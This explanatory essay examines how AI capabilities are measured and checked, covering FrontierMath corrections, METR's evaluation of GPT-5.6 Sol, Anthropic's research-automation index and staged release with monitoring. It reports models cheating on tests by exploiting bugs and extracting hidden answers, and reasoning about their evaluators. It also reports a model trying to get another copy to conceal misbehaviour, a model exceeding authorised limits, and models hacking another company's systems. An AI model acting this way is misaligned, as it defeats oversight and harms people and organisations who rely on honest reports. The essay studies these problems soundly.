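FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the flags. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the new version that followed in June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the original 350.

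The errors had hidden some of the models' ability. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* notes that scores rose on the corrected version, while the models' rankings stayed broadly similar. If the answer key is wrong, every model that solves the problem loses the point, so a comparison between models can still be valid despite many errors. Memorization is a bigger problem for comparisons, because one model may have seen the answers in training and another may not. Unequal access to the problems could have the same effect, and Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

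Even reliable scores may not show that one model is better at everything. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but behind it in software engineering (164 to 167). Which model is better for a company depends on what the company wants it to do.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

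Epoch AI could correct its wrong answers, but it is harder to correct for a model that looks for ways around the test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had this difficulty when it tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow. In one task it submitted trial solutions containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts:

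| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have done the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. METR does not consider any of the three resulting figures robust.

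Unlike the errors in FrontierMath, this problem can change how the models rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, for which METR had estimated at least 16 hours. 270 hours would put it far above both.

METR therefore relied on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond existing models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also puts the model below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR's conclusion is plausible, but a trend is weak evidence about whether a particular model has departed from it, and detecting such departures is one of the main purposes of testing.

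OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that this review was meant only to protect confidential information and did not change any conclusions, but it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Work that a clock can judge

Developers have better measures for some kinds of work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company gives every model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

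Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so real training runs have not become 52 times as fast. But all the models start with the same code, and measuring how long a program takes to run doesn't require skill at this kind of programming. The comparison is therefore convincing as long as the correctness checks are reliable, which the checks for Sakana AI's kernels were not.

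In another of Anthropic's experiments, Claude agents had to find ways for a weaker AI model to supervise the training of a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, with about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and decided how to score it. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the score was only a proxy for what the company would need in practice.

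### Research that people have to judge

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) studied work without such a score. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may be too critical of other people's answers to their own questions.

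Anthropic has tried to measure research judgment directly. It collected 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only what had happened before each moment, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's decision. That copy chose the suggestions of Claude Opus 4.5 in 51 per cent of cases and those of Mythos Preview in 64 per cent.

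These figures don't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The judge also had the outcome of the researcher's choice, but could only estimate the outcome of the model's suggestion, because nobody had tried it.

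Anthropic also uses Claude as a judge to measure how often Claude succeeds at programming tasks. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, a rise of 50 percentage points in six months. The judge counts a session as successful if Claude clearly did what the user wanted and needed no corrections. A session containing a fault that neither the user nor the judge noticed would therefore count as a success.

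### How much faster AI research has become

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means Claude can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

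IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, explains how Anthropic made the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Anthropic's own models therefore estimated how much of its research they do. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators about as much access to its systems and data as its employees have. The evaluators could then check the ratings for bias.

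The index measures who does the work, but not how much faster the research advances. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with working without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which Anthropic thinks is somewhat too high.

METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its size and wording, and because people find it hard to estimate such effects accurately. By August, Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

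A large gain in one part of the work can produce a much smaller gain overall, a principle called Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes 16 hours, with eight spent writing code and eight spent deciding what to try and checking the results. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the project still takes nine hours, so it is only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the project would be only twice as fast.

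Anthropic reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that human code review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. The company ran it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website.

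Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found a similar gap between code and finished software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that AI raised coding activity in their study by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding increase in downloads. Slow checking could explain some of this difference, but developers may also write more code they never intended to release, and downloads depend on whether people want more software.

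Checking therefore probably slows AI development somewhat, though none of these figures isolates its effect. The companies still produce models that outsiders rate more highly. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index, which both companies cite.

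### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Tests can also delay a model's release by revealing a problem. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

This delay supports Arbon's view that testing slows machines down, but not his view that nobody can test them well enough, because OpenAI noticed the fault before the public received the model. The example also shows that a more capable version isn't necessarily better, since it may do more things that nobody asked for.

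A repaired version may be harder to judge than the faulty one, because showing that violations are rare takes far more trials than finding a few. The trials would be even less informative if the model recognized them as tests and behaved differently. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about how its testers were evaluating it.

### How people improve software without a general method

Human developers have no general way to validate software either, yet they keep improving complex programs. They test what they can, then rely on *staged release*. A company gives the new version to a small share of its users and monitors crashes, complaints and other signs of trouble. If all goes well, it gives the version to more people. Otherwise it rolls back the change and looks for the fault.

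Suppose a million drivers each use a route planner once a day, and the company gives a new version to 1 per cent of them. The new version then plans 10,000 routes a day. A fault that affects one route in 10,000 would reach about one driver on the first day, compared with about a hundred if everyone had the new version. By the 3/n rule, ten days without a failure would show that the new version fails on at most about 3 routes in 100,000.

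A self-improving machine could use the same procedure. It would make mistakes, as people do, but it could keep improving if it caught and corrected enough of them. Bun's developers similarly repaired the regressions in its AI-written version.

AI companies already use parts of this procedure. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI has limited GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, to approved customers. Inside Anthropic, about 30,000 Claude agents do research and engineering at any given time. Raj reports that an automatic monitor checks each action before it happens and blocks about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records of the agents' work each week, and people receive about 50 of the most serious cases. People see about one flagged record in 2,000, so this depends on the automatic system passing on the right ones.

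### Objections to the comparison with people

The comparison may be too favourable to machines, because human developers also draw on judgment from outside the software. They know what a late delivery means to a customer, and customers tell them when something is wrong. A machine could read the same complaints, but people would still be doing part of its validation. They need not be as intelligent as the machine, since a driver can tell she is late without knowing how to plan a better route. But neither she nor the machine would learn much from a fault she never notices, as in Wentworth's refrigerator example.

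Feedback from the real world can also be slow. Anthropic makes this point about medicine, where no amount of intelligence can immediately reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Testing a new medical adviser on thousands of patients at once would give a machine more evidence, but the evidence wouldn't arrive any sooner. Progress in medicine could therefore be much slower than in programming or mathematics.

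Some errors may stay hidden even after a long wait. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI had also described incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR writes that it might become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they could have learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected faults could therefore mean that a new model has improved or that it hides more of its faults. METR concludes that ordinary testing before release cannot determine which is true, and that evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems.

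Rolling back an AI system also cannot undo harm it has caused outside the machine it runs on. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A faulty route planner seldom causes this kind of damage, so experience with ordinary software is a poor guide to the risk of a staged release.

### Whether checking can keep up

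Anthropic expects people to move most of their effort into oversight, validation and verification if AI systems begin to build their successors. It thinks people still have an advantage in some abilities, including knowing which results to trust. It also thinks people may fail to build and verify the tools needed to tell whether each generation of AI is becoming more or less aligned with what people want.

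But Anthropic also suggests that AI systems may eventually acquire good research judgment, just as they learned to explain jokes. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is some support for this, although the 20 per cent result shows that the models still had much room to improve. If their judgment did improve, they could take over some of the checking that people now do, but they might still share the mistakes of the models whose work they were checking.

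OpenAI reports that flaws in benchmarks have recently become easier to find because its models can inspect the tasks, the tests and many attempted solutions in detail. The AI-assisted review of FrontierMath supports this. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, however, engineers identified tests that checked too little as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the tasks, while agents did so in only 4.1 per cent. Missing this fault is a particularly serious weakness in a gate, because the agents may then accept incomplete work.

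In mathematics, developers can avoid much of the difficulty by asking for proofs that a computer can check. Epoch AI did this in September 2026 with a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, because checking proofs written in ordinary language takes a lot of expert work. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already translated 50 of the problems into Lean, and Epoch AI had an AI system translate the other 18. As with any specification, people still have to judge whether a translated problem means what Erdős intended. Epoch AI's staff have reviewed its 18 translations and found no errors so far, but they say they are not experts in Lean and may have missed some.
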